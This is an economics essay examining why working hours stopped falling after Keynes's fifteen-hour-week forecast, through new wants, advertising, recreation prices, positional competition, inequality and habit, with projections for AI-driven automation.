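People work for pay only as long as they want something that money can buy. One explanation for Keynes's error is that inventors kept creating new things to want. Nobody in 1930 could buy antibiotics, a heart bypass or a mobile phone, however rich they were. If shops had kept selling only the goods of 1930, people might well have chosen to work much less as their incomes rose sevenfold. New goods could also explain why an extra pound keeps so much of its value as people get richer, a pattern that Boppart and Krusell's rule describes but doesn't explain.

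This explanation often conflates three changes that affect working hours differently. Some goods are new, in that no quantity of older goods could replace them. They give people a reason to earn more, but a family can refuse them and live as it did before. Other goods are better versions of old ones, such as a house with a bathroom. A family can save money by choosing the old version, but only if somebody still sells it. And some goods have become necessary because nearly everyone has them. Once most families owned cars, builders put shops and workplaces where only drivers could easily reach them, so a family needed a car to do what it had once done on foot. Such goods raise the income people need to maintain the same standard of living, even if they don't want to outrank their neighbours.

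### Living at the 1930 standard

In a June 2026 article, the Swiss think tank Avenir Suisse claimed that a fifteen-hour week would easily pay for the living standard of 1930. It added that few people would choose this, because they would have to give up washing machines, cars and holidays by the sea. The article included no calculation, but official American figures are good enough for a rough one.

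Average after-tax income in 1930 was $7,231 a person in 2017 prices, or about $9,000 in 2024 prices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median American wage at $23.80 an hour in May 2024. Someone who works short hours at that wage owes little or no income tax and keeps about $22 an hour after payroll taxes. Earning $9,000 at that rate takes 409 hours a year, or about 8 hours a week, for each person in the household.

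| Household | Paid work needed each week |
|---|---|
| One adult | 8 hours |
| Two adults and two children, both adults working | 16 hours each |
| Two adults and two children, one adult working | 31 hours |

Keynes's fifteen-hour week is therefore about right for a family with two earners, but this is a coincidence, because he never worked out what fifteen hours of work would buy. A man supporting a wife and two children on the median wage would still need to work 31 hours a week. These figures are slightly too high because people in 1930 saved some of their income.

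Few people live this way, partly because it would feel like poverty. The family of four would have $36,000 a year, and the federal poverty line for a family that size was $31,200 in 2024. An adult living alone on $9,000 would be far below the single-person line of $15,060. That line is nearly half the line for four because living alone doesn't cut rent and heating to a quarter.

A family would also struggle to buy the 1930 standard at the 1930 price. At the 1940 census nearly half of American homes still lacked complete plumbing, and a landlord could not legally rent out most of those homes today. Nobody sells health insurance that covers only the treatments of 1930. Many part-time jobs pay much less than the median wage, and at $15 an hour each parent would need to work 25 hours instead of 16. The family would also need time for the unpaid work that the old standard required, such as washing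 clothes by hand.

Official price indices don't measure what the old basket would cost today, because they are updated as people buy different things. Some items in the old basket have become almost free. Kopytov and colleagues note that a cinema ticket in 1919 cost about as much, after inflation, as a month of video streaming does now. Other items, such as a live-in maid, have become very expensive.

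The calculation therefore only partly supports the new-wants explanation. Families spend most of their extra income on things the average family of 1930 didn't have, but they could not turn down all of those things and work less instead.

New goods also fail to explain when and where hours stopped falling. Electric light, cars, radio and cinema spread while the working week was shrinking fast. Germans and Americans can buy much the same phones and cars today, yet Americans work about 35 per cent more hours a year. New wants could explain these differences only if something stimulated those wants more strongly in post-war America than elsewhere, and advertising is the obvious candidate.

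### Galbraith and Hayek

The American economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958), that the economy produces wants along with the goods that satisfy them. It does so passively when people see what their neighbours have, and actively through advertising and salesmanship. Economists usually justify more production by pointing to unsatisfied wants, but Galbraith thought this justification fails if the production created the wants. He compared this reasoning to praising a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel that the squirrel is turning. He inferred that the wants are weak because they need so much encouragement, whereas nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food.

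Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist who defended free markets, replied in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He accepted that people would not want most goods if others didn't produce them. Innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex, he wrote, and people learn the rest. But he denied that this makes the learned wants unimportant. Nobody wanted Jane Austen's novels before she wrote them, and schools deliberately teach children to like literature. Hayek also thought that Keynes's two classes of needs, absolute and relative, were extremes that left out most of what civilised people want. A person may want a piano without needing it to survive and without caring whether the neighbours have one.

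Hayek's second argument was that no single producer can decide what people will want, although producers together help shape people's tastes. Each producer tries to influence buyers, but so do its rivals, and buyers also learn from one another.

Hayek is right that a want can be both learned and important. For working hours, though, it matters more that he and Galbraith agreed that wants grow along with output. If they do, people will go on wanting income whether the wants are noble or silly. Hayek's point about rival producers is also incomplete. Car makers and furniture makers may cancel out each other's advertising, but both urge people to spend, and hardly anyone pays to advertise an unpaid afternoon off. Evidence is therefore needed to determine whether advertising lengthens the working week.

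### Whether advertising lengthens hours

The most direct evidence comes from Keith Cowling and his co-authors. In an early study of American factory workers from 1919 to 1976, Brack and Cowling estimated that hours rise by 0.18 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in advertising. They concluded that the growth of advertising had made the working year 27 per cent longer than it would otherwise have been. They seem to have multiplied 0.18 by the 150 per cent growth in advertising. Compounding the effect properly gives 18 per cent (2.5^0.18 = 1.18).

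Cowling and Poolsombat, in *Advertising And Labour Supply*, extended the work to the postwar period. Inflation-adjusted advertising spending per head in America nearly quadrupled between the 1940s and the 1990s. They estimated that a 1 per cent rise in advertising goes with a rise of 0.12 per cent in men's weekly hours, 0.17 per cent in women's and 0.26 per cent in factory workers' yearly hours. Cowling, Poolsombat and Tomlinson (2011), in *Advertising and labour supply*, again found that advertising had a significant effect. Fraser and Paton (2003), in *Does advertising increase labour supply?*, found that both men's and women's hours rose with advertising in Britain between 1952 and 1997.

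The American estimates are too large to believe. The factory figure implies that a 2,000-hour working year would have shrunk to about 1,400 hours if advertising had not grown. The study also finds that higher pay makes people work more, whereas Brack and Cowling had found that it makes them work less. Advertising, pay, television ownership and women's employment all rose over the same decades, and about fifty years of national data aren't enough to separate their effects reliably. Causation may also run the other way, since firms have more reason to advertise to people who are earning more.

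Cowling and Poolsombat conclude that advertising matters more than taxes, but they seem to have misread their own result. They measure advertising in logarithms and taxes in percentage points, so their tax figure of 0.014 for men means that each extra percentage point of tax cuts hours by 1.4 per cent. On that reading, a ten-point difference in tax changes men's hours by about 13 per cent, while doubling advertising changes them by only 9 per cent.

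*Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, by Molinari and Turino, presents a model of the American economy in which advertising makes people less satisfied with what they have, fitted to quarterly data from 1976 to 2006. The estimates suggest that advertising not only moves customers between firms, which would leave total spending unchanged, but also enlarges the market. In the model, advertising raises consumption by about 7 per cent and hours worked by 11 per cent, and leaves people worse off because the extra work outweighs the extra goods. Because the model assumes that advertising creates dissatisfaction, it is better evidence about the size of such an effect than about whether it exists.

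If the 11 per cent figure is right, abolishing all advertising would cut a forty-hour week to about 36 hours. Advertising may well explain part of the difference between America and Europe, but it can't explain most of the gap between forty hours and fifteen.

### Goods that make free time better

New goods can also make people want to work less. Gary Becker argued in 1965 that people get little from goods alone, because they also need time to use them. A television, for example, is useless to someone who is never at home. So cheaper or better entertainment can lead people to work less even if their pay stays the same.

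Kopytov and colleagues measured this effect using the price of recreational goods and services. Relative to other prices, it has fallen by about 0.75 per cent a year in the United States since 1900, and by an average of 1.48 per cent a year across the 42 countries they studied. They estimate that when the price falls one percentage point a year faster, hours worked per person fall about a quarter of a point a year faster. At the American rate, this comes to a 17 per cent fall in hours over a century. They estimate that the effect is about a third the size of the income effect.

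Other estimates vary widely. Kopytov and colleagues report that Owen attributed a quarter of the fall in American working hours between 1900 and 1961 to cheaper recreation, while Vandenbroucke put the share at only 7 per cent for 1900 to 1950. The effect probably exists, but its size depends a lot on the model.

Recreation prices may also help explain why the best-educated Americans, whose pay rose fastest, have the least leisure. Less educated people spend more of their recreation budget on audio and video equipment, which has become much cheaper, while graduates spend more on club memberships, lessons and tickets, which have become more expensive. Kopytov and colleagues find that these price changes were a major cause of the growing gap in leisure, and that changes in pay alone would have narrowed it.

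The spread of television is a good test because regulators controlled when each American city got a station, so people in some cities could watch years before similar people in others. Fenton and Koenig (2025), in *Labor Supply and Entertainment Innovations*, compared these groups' work histories in Social Security records. A new station reduced the share of people in work by about 0.3 percentage points. According to a summary in the American Economic Association's *Entertainment technology and work behavior* (2025), the effect came mainly from older people, who retired about two months earlier on average. Among people under 50, the effect was close to zero.

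Better television can increase paid work. *Television and the Labour Supply* examines Britain's switch from analogue to digital television, which happened at different times in different places. The switch raised employment, mainly because more mothers took part-time jobs. Children watched more television and mothers spent fewer hours on housework, so the new service seems to have freed mothers' time partly by keeping children occupied.

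Video games have had a clearer effect on young American men. *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (Aguiar, Bils and colleagues, 2020) found that men aged 21 to 30 increased their recreational computer use by 60 per cent, or 2.7 hours a week, between 2004–07 and 2014–17. Because this could have happened simply because they lost work and had more free time, the paper used differences between states and industries, including those caused by the 2008 recession, to estimate how young men spend extra free time. It estimates that extra leisure alone would have raised computer use by 22 per cent, and attributes the other 38 percentage points to better games and computers.

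They calculate that this improvement cut young men's working hours by 2.2 per cent, or about fifty minutes a week, which is nearly half of the total fall. They found no such effect on older men. Young men had also become much more likely to live with older relatives, who could help pay their bills when they worked less.

These effects are small compared with Keynes's forecast. Better entertainment can also replace other ways of spending free time. Young men's total time on other leisure activities fell, and *A Quantitative Model of Non-Marriage and Fertility* (2026) attributes a significant part of the recent fall in marriages and births to better leisure technology.

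### Time as a limit on consumption

Becker's idea has a second consequence, which Linder developed in *The Harried Leisure Class*. Because consumption takes time, a good has two costs:

full price = money price + (hourly wage × hours needed to enjoy it)

Suppose a play costs £10 and takes three hours, while a restaurant meal delivered to the door costs £50 and takes half an hour. For someone who earns £20 an hour, the play costs £70 and the meal £60 once her time is included. If her pay doubles, the play costs £130 and the meal £70. She now has a stronger reason to order meals and skip plays, even though their money prices haven't changed. The economist William Baumol concluded that growing productivity reduces demand for things that take a long time to enjoy. People also start doing two things at once, such as eating while watching a film. Tabarrok, quoted by Conversable Economist, adds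 that this doesn't make people worse off, since they are responding to higher pay.

Some goods take time to enjoy, which limits how much they can keep people at work. A person can own ten video games but can't play ten at once, so beyond some point a free evening is more useful to her than more income. Other goods cost a lot but take almost no extra time to use. A larger house, a safer car or a better cancer treatment can make higher pay worth having without making anyone want a shorter week. Whether new goods lengthen or shorten working hours depends on which kind inventors produce.

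Over the past century, new leisure products have given people reasons both to work more and to work less. Keynes associated free time with friends, books and paintings, which cost little. Bibow's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* observes that leisure has since become a large industry, and that its products may be among the things people keep working to afford. A fortnight abroad, for example, takes money as well as time off. The internet has pushed the other way, since advertisers pay for much online entertainment and users get it free. Kopytov and colleagues describe a model by Rachel in which companies compete for people's attention by improving free entertainment, and working hours fall as a result. Advertising may therefore encourage people to earn more so they can buy what they see advertised, while also funding free entertainment that makes time off more enjoyable.

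### New wants when machines do the work

Economists often use new wants to argue that AI won't end work either. One example, from a 2026 essay on Econlib, is the washing machine, which freed women from hours of laundry. Many of them took paid jobs instead of more leisure. According to the essay, AI will follow the same pattern, because people will discover new wants and new jobs will appear to satisfy them.

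That prediction is probably right that people will want new things, but it doesn't follow that they will have work. Women who stopped washing clothes by hand could find employers who needed them. New wants create work for people only if people help to meet them, and under full automation they wouldn't have to. People might then want many new things but have no way to earn the money for them.

New goods could still create work if buyers wanted people to provide them. In his Forethought essay, Trammell doubts that this demand will last, because enjoying human work takes time that better machine-made experiences will also compete for. Most people would refuse a free ticket to a dull film. Trammell thinks that in the same way, passengers who prefer driverless taxis would not use human drivers even if the rides were free. His formula for this is

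u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

As in his earlier formula, u is wellbeing and K is the quantity of machine-made goods. L is now the share of a person's time spent on things people provide, and N is the quality of the machine-made goods. When K is large, e^(−K) is close to zero, so an hour with machine-made goods is worth about N and an hour with things people provide is worth 1. If N is 0.8, the person spends all her time on things people provide. If N rises to 1.2, she spends none of her time on them, even if human work is free.

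The sudden switch comes from assuming that an hour spent on something is worth the same however many hours the person has already spent on it. In practice, someone who has watched machine-made films all week may well want to hear a human singer on Saturday. Trammell also accepts that people may always prefer watching human footballers and chess players. But his argument weakens the hope that human-intrinsic goods will employ most people, because each customer has only so many hours. It applies less to things that take little of the buyer's time, such as a handmade coat, though Trammell points out that these compete for space in the house.

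In the rising-wage case, new wants will probably keep the fall in hours slow, as they have before. The main uncertainty is entertainment. If AI made recreation prices fall by 5 per cent a year, and the estimate by Kopytov and colleagues still held, a forty-hour week would shrink to about 27 hours in thirty years, before counting any effect of higher pay. This is a large extrapolation from an estimate based on much slower price falls, and new medical treatments or better houses could give people reasons to work more. Even so, better uses for free time could shorten the week more than higher pay does.

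New wants are a much weaker reason to expect long hours in the shared-income case. Someone who receives $100,000 a year without working and could earn $10 an hour would have to work ten hours a week to pay for a new product that costs $5,000 a year. She could instead cut her other spending by 5 per cent, or wait for her unearned income to grow. New products would give her much reason to take a job only if an hour's work paid well compared with her unearned income. Plenty of good machine-made entertainment would also give her more to do at home.

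If income were not shared, people without capital would look for work to pay for food and rent, even if nobody ever invented another product. Whether they found any would depend partly on what the owners of the machines wanted. The owners' new wants would create jobs only where they preferred human work to a machine's. Trammell's point about time matters most here, because a small number of rich customers have few hours between them to enjoy anyone's services.

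## Positional goods and the race for rank

Economists call goods positional when they are worth having mainly because most people can't have them. A family can enjoy a dishwasher, by contrast, whether or not the neighbours own one. Economic growth can't give everyone more positional goods, and competition for them might keep people working long hours however much machines produce, because it never ends. Keynes mentioned such wants, which he called relative needs, but left them out of his forecast.

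Positional goods include both goods wanted for rank and goods in fixed supply. The American economist Thorstein Veblen described the desire for rank in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899). He thought people spend partly to show they can afford to, and copy those above them. The British economist Fred Hirsch was more concerned with fixed supply in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Suppose 1,000 families want to live on a beach with room for 100 houses. If every family's income doubles, the houses roughly double in price and the same 100 families live there. Even a family that doesn't care about rank has to outbid 900 others to live on the beach.

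*Are Positional Externalities Different?* describes standard economic theory as assuming that people's satisfaction depends mainly on how much they consume in absolute terms. The economist Robert Frank argues that for many goods, satisfaction also depends heavily on what others have, and that this leads people to work too much.

### A game between two workers

Two neighbours, A and B, can each work 30 or 40 hours a week. The table shows their scores for each outcome, with A's first. Each score reflects goods, free time and rank.

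| | B works 30 hours | B works 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| **A works 30 hours** | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| **A works 40 hours** | 12, 5 | 8, 8 |

A does better by working 40 hours than 30, whether B works 30 (12 points instead of 10) or 40 (8 instead of 5). The same is true for B, so both work 40 hours and score 8. Both would prefer to work 30 and score 10, but whoever cut back alone would drop to 5. They would therefore both gain from a rule that held them both to 30.

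The result depends on income being more positional than leisure. If neither neighbour cared about rank, each would score 10 for working 30 hours and 8 for working 40, whatever the other did, so earning more than the neighbour adds 4 points and earning less costs 5. Suppose that having more free time than the neighbour also adds 4 points and having less costs 5. If A works 40 hours while B works 30, A scores 8 + 4 − 5 = 7 and B scores 10 − 5 + 4 = 9. A would have scored 10 by staying at 30 hours, and the same holds for B, so neither neighbour gains by working 40.

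With these scores, long hours are certain only if rank in free time counts less than 40 per cent as much as rank in income. Between 40 and 75 per cent, each neighbour does best by copying the other, so both could settle at 30 hours or both at 40. In the same way, two equally rich countries might settle on different working weeks.

Veblen thought goods impress people more than leisure does because city dwellers live among strangers, who can see a person's coat but not her free afternoons. Most surveys find that people care less about rank in holidays and working hours than about rank in income. But *How Much do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* (2005) found that people also care how their holidays compare with other people's, and that they value cars and houses partly for their own sake. Free time can therefore confer some rank, which weakens the race but may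 not end it.

### Copying the rich

Bowles and Park (2005), in *Emulation, Inequality, and Work Hours*, turned Veblen's idea into a formula for the hours of someone who compares herself with a richer group:

her hours = a + v × (their pay ÷ her pay) × their hours

Here a is how many hours she would work if she ignored the rich, and v is how strongly she compares herself with them (it is not the v in Boppart and Krusell's rule). Suppose a is 30 hours, v is 0.1, and the rich earn three times her hourly pay and work 30 hours. She then works 30 + 0.1 × 3 × 30 = 39 hours. If their pay rises to four times hers, she works 42.

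If everyone's pay doubles, a worker who wants to keep up with the rich works the same hours as before. A steady wish to copy the rich therefore makes the working week longer than it would otherwise be, but it can't explain why the week stopped shrinking. It could explain that only if inequality had grown or people had come to compare themselves with the rich more.

One rich person can set the standard for many others, which multiplies the harm. If each rich person sets the standard for ten others, total wellbeing in the formula is highest when the rich work only seven and a half hours. Bowles and Park conclude that a tax aimed at the spending of the rich would address the problem better than a flat tax on everyone's consumption.

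### What people choose

Many people say they would accept a much lower income in exchange for higher rank. In *Is more always better?*, Solnick and Hemenway (1998) asked people to choose between earning $50,000 while others earn $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earn $200,000. According to Harvard Magazine, the survey went to 257 staff, faculty and students at Harvard's School of Public Health, and 48 per cent of those who answered preferred the lower income with the higher rank. But respondents gave up no actual income by answering, and the choice didn't involve working longer.

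Obst (2025), in *Keeping Up by Working More*, tested something much closer to the two-person game. In 2021, a group of 154 German students made choices for an imaginary future relative who earns €26,000 a year after tax for a 35-hour week. The relative could either earn €4,000 more a year or work five fewer hours a week. In one version, half of the relative's colleagues took the money and half took the time, so the choice determined whether the relative earned more or less than average. In the other, everyone, including the relative, had the same hours and pay.

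When rank was at stake, 47 per cent of the students chose the money, compared with 36 per cent when it was not. Among those who also preferred rank to income on a question like Solnick and Hemenway's, the figures were 50 and 29 per cent. The difference between the two versions supports the theory, but it is small. If 11.4 per cent of people work five hours longer, the average week grows by 34 minutes. A race for rank that went on for years might add more, but the students' choices were hypothetical.

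The students' reasons are also unclear. When Obst told them how the relative would spend the extra money, rank made a clear difference for clothes, food, education, health and pensions, but not for cars or jewellery. Students' perceptions of a purchase's visibility did not predict the effect of rank, which fits badly with Veblen's emphasis on display.

Studies of real decisions have to separate the effect of rank from everything else that affects work. In *Relative Income Concerns and the Rise in Married Women's Employment* (1995, published in final form in 1998), Neumark and Postlewaite compared American sisters and found that a woman was more likely to have a job if her sister had one. The sisters' shared upbringing might explain this, so Neumark and Postlewaite devoted much of the study to ruling that out.

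*Why we compete* (UCI School of Social Sciences, 2015) reports that a woman without a job was more likely to take one if her sister's husband earned more than her own. A low-earning husband gives his wife a reason to work whatever her sister's husband earns, so the comparison is evidence that rank matters only when it is made between women whose own husbands earn similar amounts. *The Second Paycheck to Keep Up with the Joneses* (Park, 2010) looked at the wives of men in full-time jobs and also found that a husband's relative income mattered a great deal. If these results are right, rank helps explain why hours per adult hardly fell in the United States, where women's rising paid work offset the fall in men's.

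### Rank at work

People also compete for rank inside firms, often because it brings higher pay later. *Rat Race Redux* (Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor, 1996) studied this competition in two large American law firms. Partners share the firm's income, so each wants new partners who will keep working hard. They can't directly observe how willing a junior lawyer is to do that, so they look at the hours she has billed. A junior who would prefer a shorter week has to bill as many hours as those who don't mind a long one. If ten juniors compete for one partnership and each bills 200 more hours a year, nine still miss out.

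Landers and colleagues conclude that juniors competing for partnerships work inefficiently long hours. In their account, the scarcity of partnerships is enough to cause this, even if nobody envies anyone. But the account fits best where managers can count hours more easily than they can judge the work, and it explains little about the hours of a bus driver on a fixed shift.

Linda Bell and Richard Freeman argued more generally that where pay is less equal, a promotion is worth more, so people work longer to win one. This could produce the same link between inequality and hours as copying the rich does.

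Unequal pay inside a firm can also make people work less. Obst reviews experiments in which workers reduced their effort or attendance when they thought pay gaps were unjustified. In one study, employees worked shorter hours if they learned that their peers earned more than they had thought, but put in more effort if they learned the same about their managers. People may work harder to reach a better-paid position that seems open to them, but resent a pay gap they see no way to close.

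### Inequality and hours across countries

Bowles and Park compared ten rich countries from 1963 to 1998. They measured inequality mainly by dividing pay at the 90th percentile by median pay. They controlled for income, unemployment, union membership and women's share of jobs. They also controlled for lasting differences between countries, so the effect they found depends mostly on how each country changed over time.

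A rise of one standard deviation in their measure of inequality goes with 3.4 per cent more working hours. They calculate that inequality accounted for 59 per cent of the gap in hours between the United States and Sweden in 1992. This figure needs caution, because they also attribute about 295 hours a year of the gap between English-speaking and Nordic countries to lasting differences such as culture and politics. Together, the two effects would exceed the whole gap between Americans and Swedes, which was 391 hours in the OECD's figures for 2000, so other factors in their estimates must narrow it.

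Bowles and Park used pay gaps between industries to separate copying the rich from competing for promotion. A furniture worker can't earn a banker's salary by working late, so these gaps give people no reason to compete for promotion. Larger gaps still predicted longer hours. This result favours Veblen's explanation but isn't conclusive, because something else, such as a government hostile to unions, could both widen pay gaps and lengthen hours. When Bowles and Park split the data at 1983, the effect was smaller in both halves and only marginally significant.

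Their estimates also allow a rough test of whether the race explains why American hours stopped falling. If the full-time week had kept shrinking by 0.4 per cent a year after 1970, it would have been about 34 hours by 2007 instead of 39. Inequality alone would explain that difference only if the pay ratio had risen by 0.8 to 0.9. A rise that large in one country would be extraordinary, since the ratio stayed between 1.3 and 2.5 in all ten countries throughout. Growing inequality is probably only part of the reason hours stopped falling.

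Pay inequality does worse at explaining why German and American working hours diverged. Germans worked 231 hours a year more than Americans in 1960 and 365 fewer in 1998. By the same estimates, the two countries' pay ratios would have had to move apart by at least 1.6 to account for that change, which is more than the whole range among the ten countries.

Falling inequality could have helped to shorten working hours over the twentieth century. CORE Econ's *Unit 3 Doing the best you can* plots data from ten countries between 1900 and 2000, and hours are generally longer where the richest 1 per cent receive a larger share of income. The data come from Oh, Park and Bowles, whose *Veblen effects, political representation, and the reduction in working time over the 20th century* (2012) attributes the fall in hours to changes in both inequality and workers' political power. Obst reports their estimate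 that a 10 per cent increase in the top income share goes with 1.3 per cent more hours. At that rate, halving the top share would shorten the working year by about 9 per cent. Since 1870, hours have fallen by about half in continental Europe and a third in English-speaking countries, so falling inequality could explain only a modest part of the decline.

### When work no longer decides rank

Long hours pay off in the two-person game only because they decide who earns more. Someone who lives on her wages and goes from 30 hours a week to 40 raises her income by a third. If she also received $100,000 a year from machines and earned $10 an hour, the same extra hours would raise her income by only about 5 per cent. If her neighbour received $150,000, she would have to work about 100 hours a week to catch up. With a gap that large, working longer can't change her rank, so she has no reason to do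 it in this game.

Equal incomes could keep people competing for rank. If everyone on a street receives exactly $100,000, a resident who earns an extra $5,000 becomes the richest person there and can outbid the others for the one house by the lake. Sharing the income from machines equally would remove most other reasons to work, but it would also reduce the extra income needed to move up in rank. Many people might still decline to work ten hours a week for the house, because anyone willing to work eleven would outbid them.

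People might also work because the rich make them feel poor, even if they have no hope of catching up. Bowles and Park's model can include unearned income. With v at 0.1 and a at 30 hours as before, the woman with $100,000 a year would take a job at $10 an hour only if the people she compared herself with spent more than about $850,000 a year. The model is hard to believe at these extremes, since she counts as having nothing once those people spend $1 million a year. But it suggests that a few very visible fortunes could keep some comfortable people at work.

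For most people, though, competition would shift from what they earn to what they own. Trammell notes in his Forethought essay that rich people already buy status through investments, such as sports teams, racehorses, newspapers and rocket companies, and that some compete simply to rank higher on the list of the wealthiest. He expects wealth to concentrate over time among people who prefer to compete this way. This competition leads them to save and invest, and it requires no human workers once machines can build and run the investments. Before then, it could lengthen working hours, because someone who expects wages to collapse has good reason to work hard now and buy shares.

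Cheaper machine-made goods won't necessarily make land more expensive, even though AI can't make more land and people seem likely to compete for it. In *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, Song (2026) proves in a simple model that the total rent on a fixed asset rises only if automation reduces real spending on the automated goods.

Suppose an economy has resources worth £100, with £40 going into automated goods and £60 into all other goods and services except land. If people always spend as much on land as on those other goods and services, rent is £60. If automated goods become so cheap that people spend only £10 on them, spending on the other goods and services rises to £90, and so does rent. If people instead buy so much more of the cheaper automated goods that they spend £60 on them, rent falls to £40.

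In the same example, a person who owns no land but has an average non-rent income gets to use only half the average amount of land. If pay were a small part of her income, extra work would help her very little, and what she owned at the start would matter much more.

### Human time as a status good

Competition for status might preserve jobs and wages even after material scarcity ends, because human time would still be scarce. If a machine could make any object for free, designer shoes would no longer impress anyone, because anybody could have a perfect copy. People who care about status would instead want things that took somebody's time to make, since the machine can't give anyone more than 24 hours in a day. They couldn't trade objects for these things, because objects would be free, so they would offer their own work in exchange.

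Shirtmakers already offer embroidered initials that make factory shirts look handmade, which suggests that some buyers associate status with human work. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect some future work to get its value from status and human connection. The desire for status seems likely to last, but it is less certain that people seeking status will choose human time over everything else that stays scarce.

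Imas and Kristof Madarasz tested how much people value having what others can't. People offered roughly twice as much for the same product when they were told that some others would be randomly barred from getting it. The buyers couldn't have been showing off, because they were anonymous, and they couldn't infer anything about the product's quality from the exclusion, because it was random.

This is good evidence that people want exclusive things but poor evidence that they want human work. Making something exclusive takes no human labour, since a company could have a machine make a single copy and then delete the design. In the art-print experiment, being the only copy raised the value of AI-made prints too, though by about half as much as for human-made ones. Human-made goods would also compete for buyers' money with beaches and old paintings, which need no new labour.

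The rank a buyer gains also depends on whose time they buy. An hour of an ordinary person's time confers little rank if everyone can afford one, so buyers who want to stand out will pay for a famous chef or singer, who can serve only a limited number of people. Trammell allows that a few top entertainers might earn a noticeable share of total income while everyone else's wages shrink as a share of the economy. In that case, most people would have no work even though a few stars were fully booked.

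Ordinary people would find jobs if the rich competed over the size of their staff, as they did in the Victorian England that Lafargue described. Time limits how many concerts a person can enjoy, but a butler takes up hardly any of his employer's time. But if 1 per cent of adults owned the machines and hired everyone else for fifteen hours a week, each owner would have to pay for 1,485 hours a week, the equivalent of 37 full-time staff. For everyone else to have a forty-hour job, each owner would need 99 staff. Some owners might want that many, but they could also spend the money on other things, such as rockets.

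If everybody owned a similar share of the machines and human time became the main status good, people would keep their jobs but would probably work longer than they wanted. Suppose A cooks for B, B gardens for A, and each works ten hours longer to buy more of the other's time. Both get more service and less free time, but neither outranks the other, as in the two-person game.

### Contests that machines fight

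Some contests are for something other than admiration. Trammell lists wars, lawsuits, hacking and marketing, where the result depends on how much each side spends compared with its rivals. Suppose two companies in a lawsuit each use 1,000 AI lawyers. If one company adds 100, its share of the legal effort rises from 50 to 52.4 per cent. If both start with 2,000, one company must add 200 to get the same increase. Each AI lawyer is then worth half as much, but there are twice as many, so lawsuits take the same share of spending as before.

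In Trammell's middle case, the share of the economy spent on a contest depends on how much extra spending affects who wins. If the evidence decides a lawsuit once both sides have enough lawyers, spending on lawsuits shrinks as a share of the economy. In a war that the larger army almost always wins, each side has reason to keep adding machines, so the share spent on weapons could keep growing.

These contests now employ many people, often for long hours, but under full automation they would continue without human workers. The race among young lawyers would end if machines did the work they now bill for, although the firms' clients would fight each other just as hard. Rivalry would no longer take up people's time, but it could use computing power that might otherwise support larger unearned incomes.

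### Hours in each case

In the rising-wage case, the race for rank continues much as it does now, and changes in inequality matter most. If AI raised the ratio of high to middle pay by 0.5, Bowles and Park's estimates imply that people would work about 9 per cent more hours. That would undo most of the fall from 40 hours a week to 35½ that Boppart and Krusell's rule predicts over thirty years. If AI narrowed the pay gap instead, the working week would shrink faster than the rule predicts.

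In the shared-income case, the desire for rank is unlikely to keep most people working long hours. If unearned incomes were large and unequal, extra work would hardly change anyone's position. If they were equal, some people would work for a small advantage, and demand for status goods that rely on human labour could provide the jobs. The status argument for human labour is most plausible when unearned incomes are equal, but it still requires many people to prefer another person's time both to exclusive machine-made goods and to their own leisure.

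If the owners of AI kept the income from it, most people would seek long hours of work whether or not they cared about rank. How many found work would depend partly on how the owners competed for status. Competing through the size of their household staffs could create many jobs, perhaps with long hours, while competing through land, companies and machines would create very few.

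## Changing preferences about work and free time

Keynes hoped that people would learn to enjoy free time and stop admiring the pursuit of money. Perhaps they instead came to like work more or free time less.

Almost any change in working hours can look like a change in preferences, so the term needs a strict definition. People's preferences have changed only if the same person, with the same pay and the same goods on offer, would now choose different hours. A woman who works longer because her pay has doubled, or because she wants to buy a newly invented phone, has the same preferences as before.

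In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker (1977) argued that their colleagues should stop explaining behaviour by changed tastes altogether. They called such explanations "a convenient crutch" for analysis that has bogged down. With working hours, for example, one could say that people came to value leisure more whenever hours fell, and work more whenever hours stopped falling. Changed tastes could account for any record of hours in this way, so citing them does not explain why hours fell or stopped falling.

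Stigler and Becker looked for hidden changes in prices and incomes rather than changes in taste. People who listen to a lot of good music tend to want more of it, which looks like a change of taste. Stigler and Becker suggested that listeners build up skill, so that each hour gives them more enjoyment. Suppose an hour at the piano gives a beginner one unit of enjoyment, and three units after some years of practice. Her desire for enjoyment hasn't changed, but an hour off work now gives her three times as much of it.

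Treating the use of free time as a skill gives a more exact form to Keynes's idea that people must learn to live well. People who work long hours get little practice at using free time, so they gain little from an extra free hour and keep working. By the same reasoning, young people would adapt faster to a life of leisure than old people, who have fewer years left to use a new skill.

The pianist's preferences have changed under the strict definition, but Stigler and Becker would say that only her skill has changed. That disagreement is mostly about words. The more important part of their warning is that any claim about preferences should lead to a prediction that could turn out to be false.

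### Getting used to more

The oldest claim is that people get used to whatever they have. Friedman traces it back to Adam Smith. A rise in spending pleases people for a while, then the novelty wears off, and they need a further rise to feel the same pleasure again. A simple version makes satisfaction depend on

spending this year − ½ × spending last year

A worker who spends £800 a week year after year scores 400. If she cuts her hours and her spending falls to £720, she scores 320 in the first year, a drop of 20 per cent. In the second year she has got used to spending less and scores 360, only 10 per cent below where she started. Because habit doubles the loss from a cut only in the first year, it can delay a fall in hours but can't permanently prevent one.

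A worker can work less without cutting her spending by taking each pay rise as free time. Habit can stop her only if she first receives each rise as money and gets used to spending it before she can exchange it for time.

If habit strongly affects how much people work, lottery winners should cut back after the win, then work somewhat more again as they get used to a more expensive life. The Swedish winners' earnings fell almost at once and stayed lower for more than ten years, which suggests that habit has little lasting effect on hours. Friedman makes a more modest claim, that habit helps explain why Americans whose incomes were growing slowly after the early 1970s didn't take even part of the gain as free time. Used this way, habit adds to the explanation based on slow pay growth but can't replace it.

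### Better jobs

In 1910, 47 per cent of American jobs were in farming, blue-collar labour or domestic service, which the economist Robert Gordon classes as "disagreeable". By 2009 the share was 3 per cent, according to Gordon's figures, cited by The Roots of Progress. Over the same period, managerial and professional jobs with little routine grew from 8 per cent of the total to more than 37 per cent.

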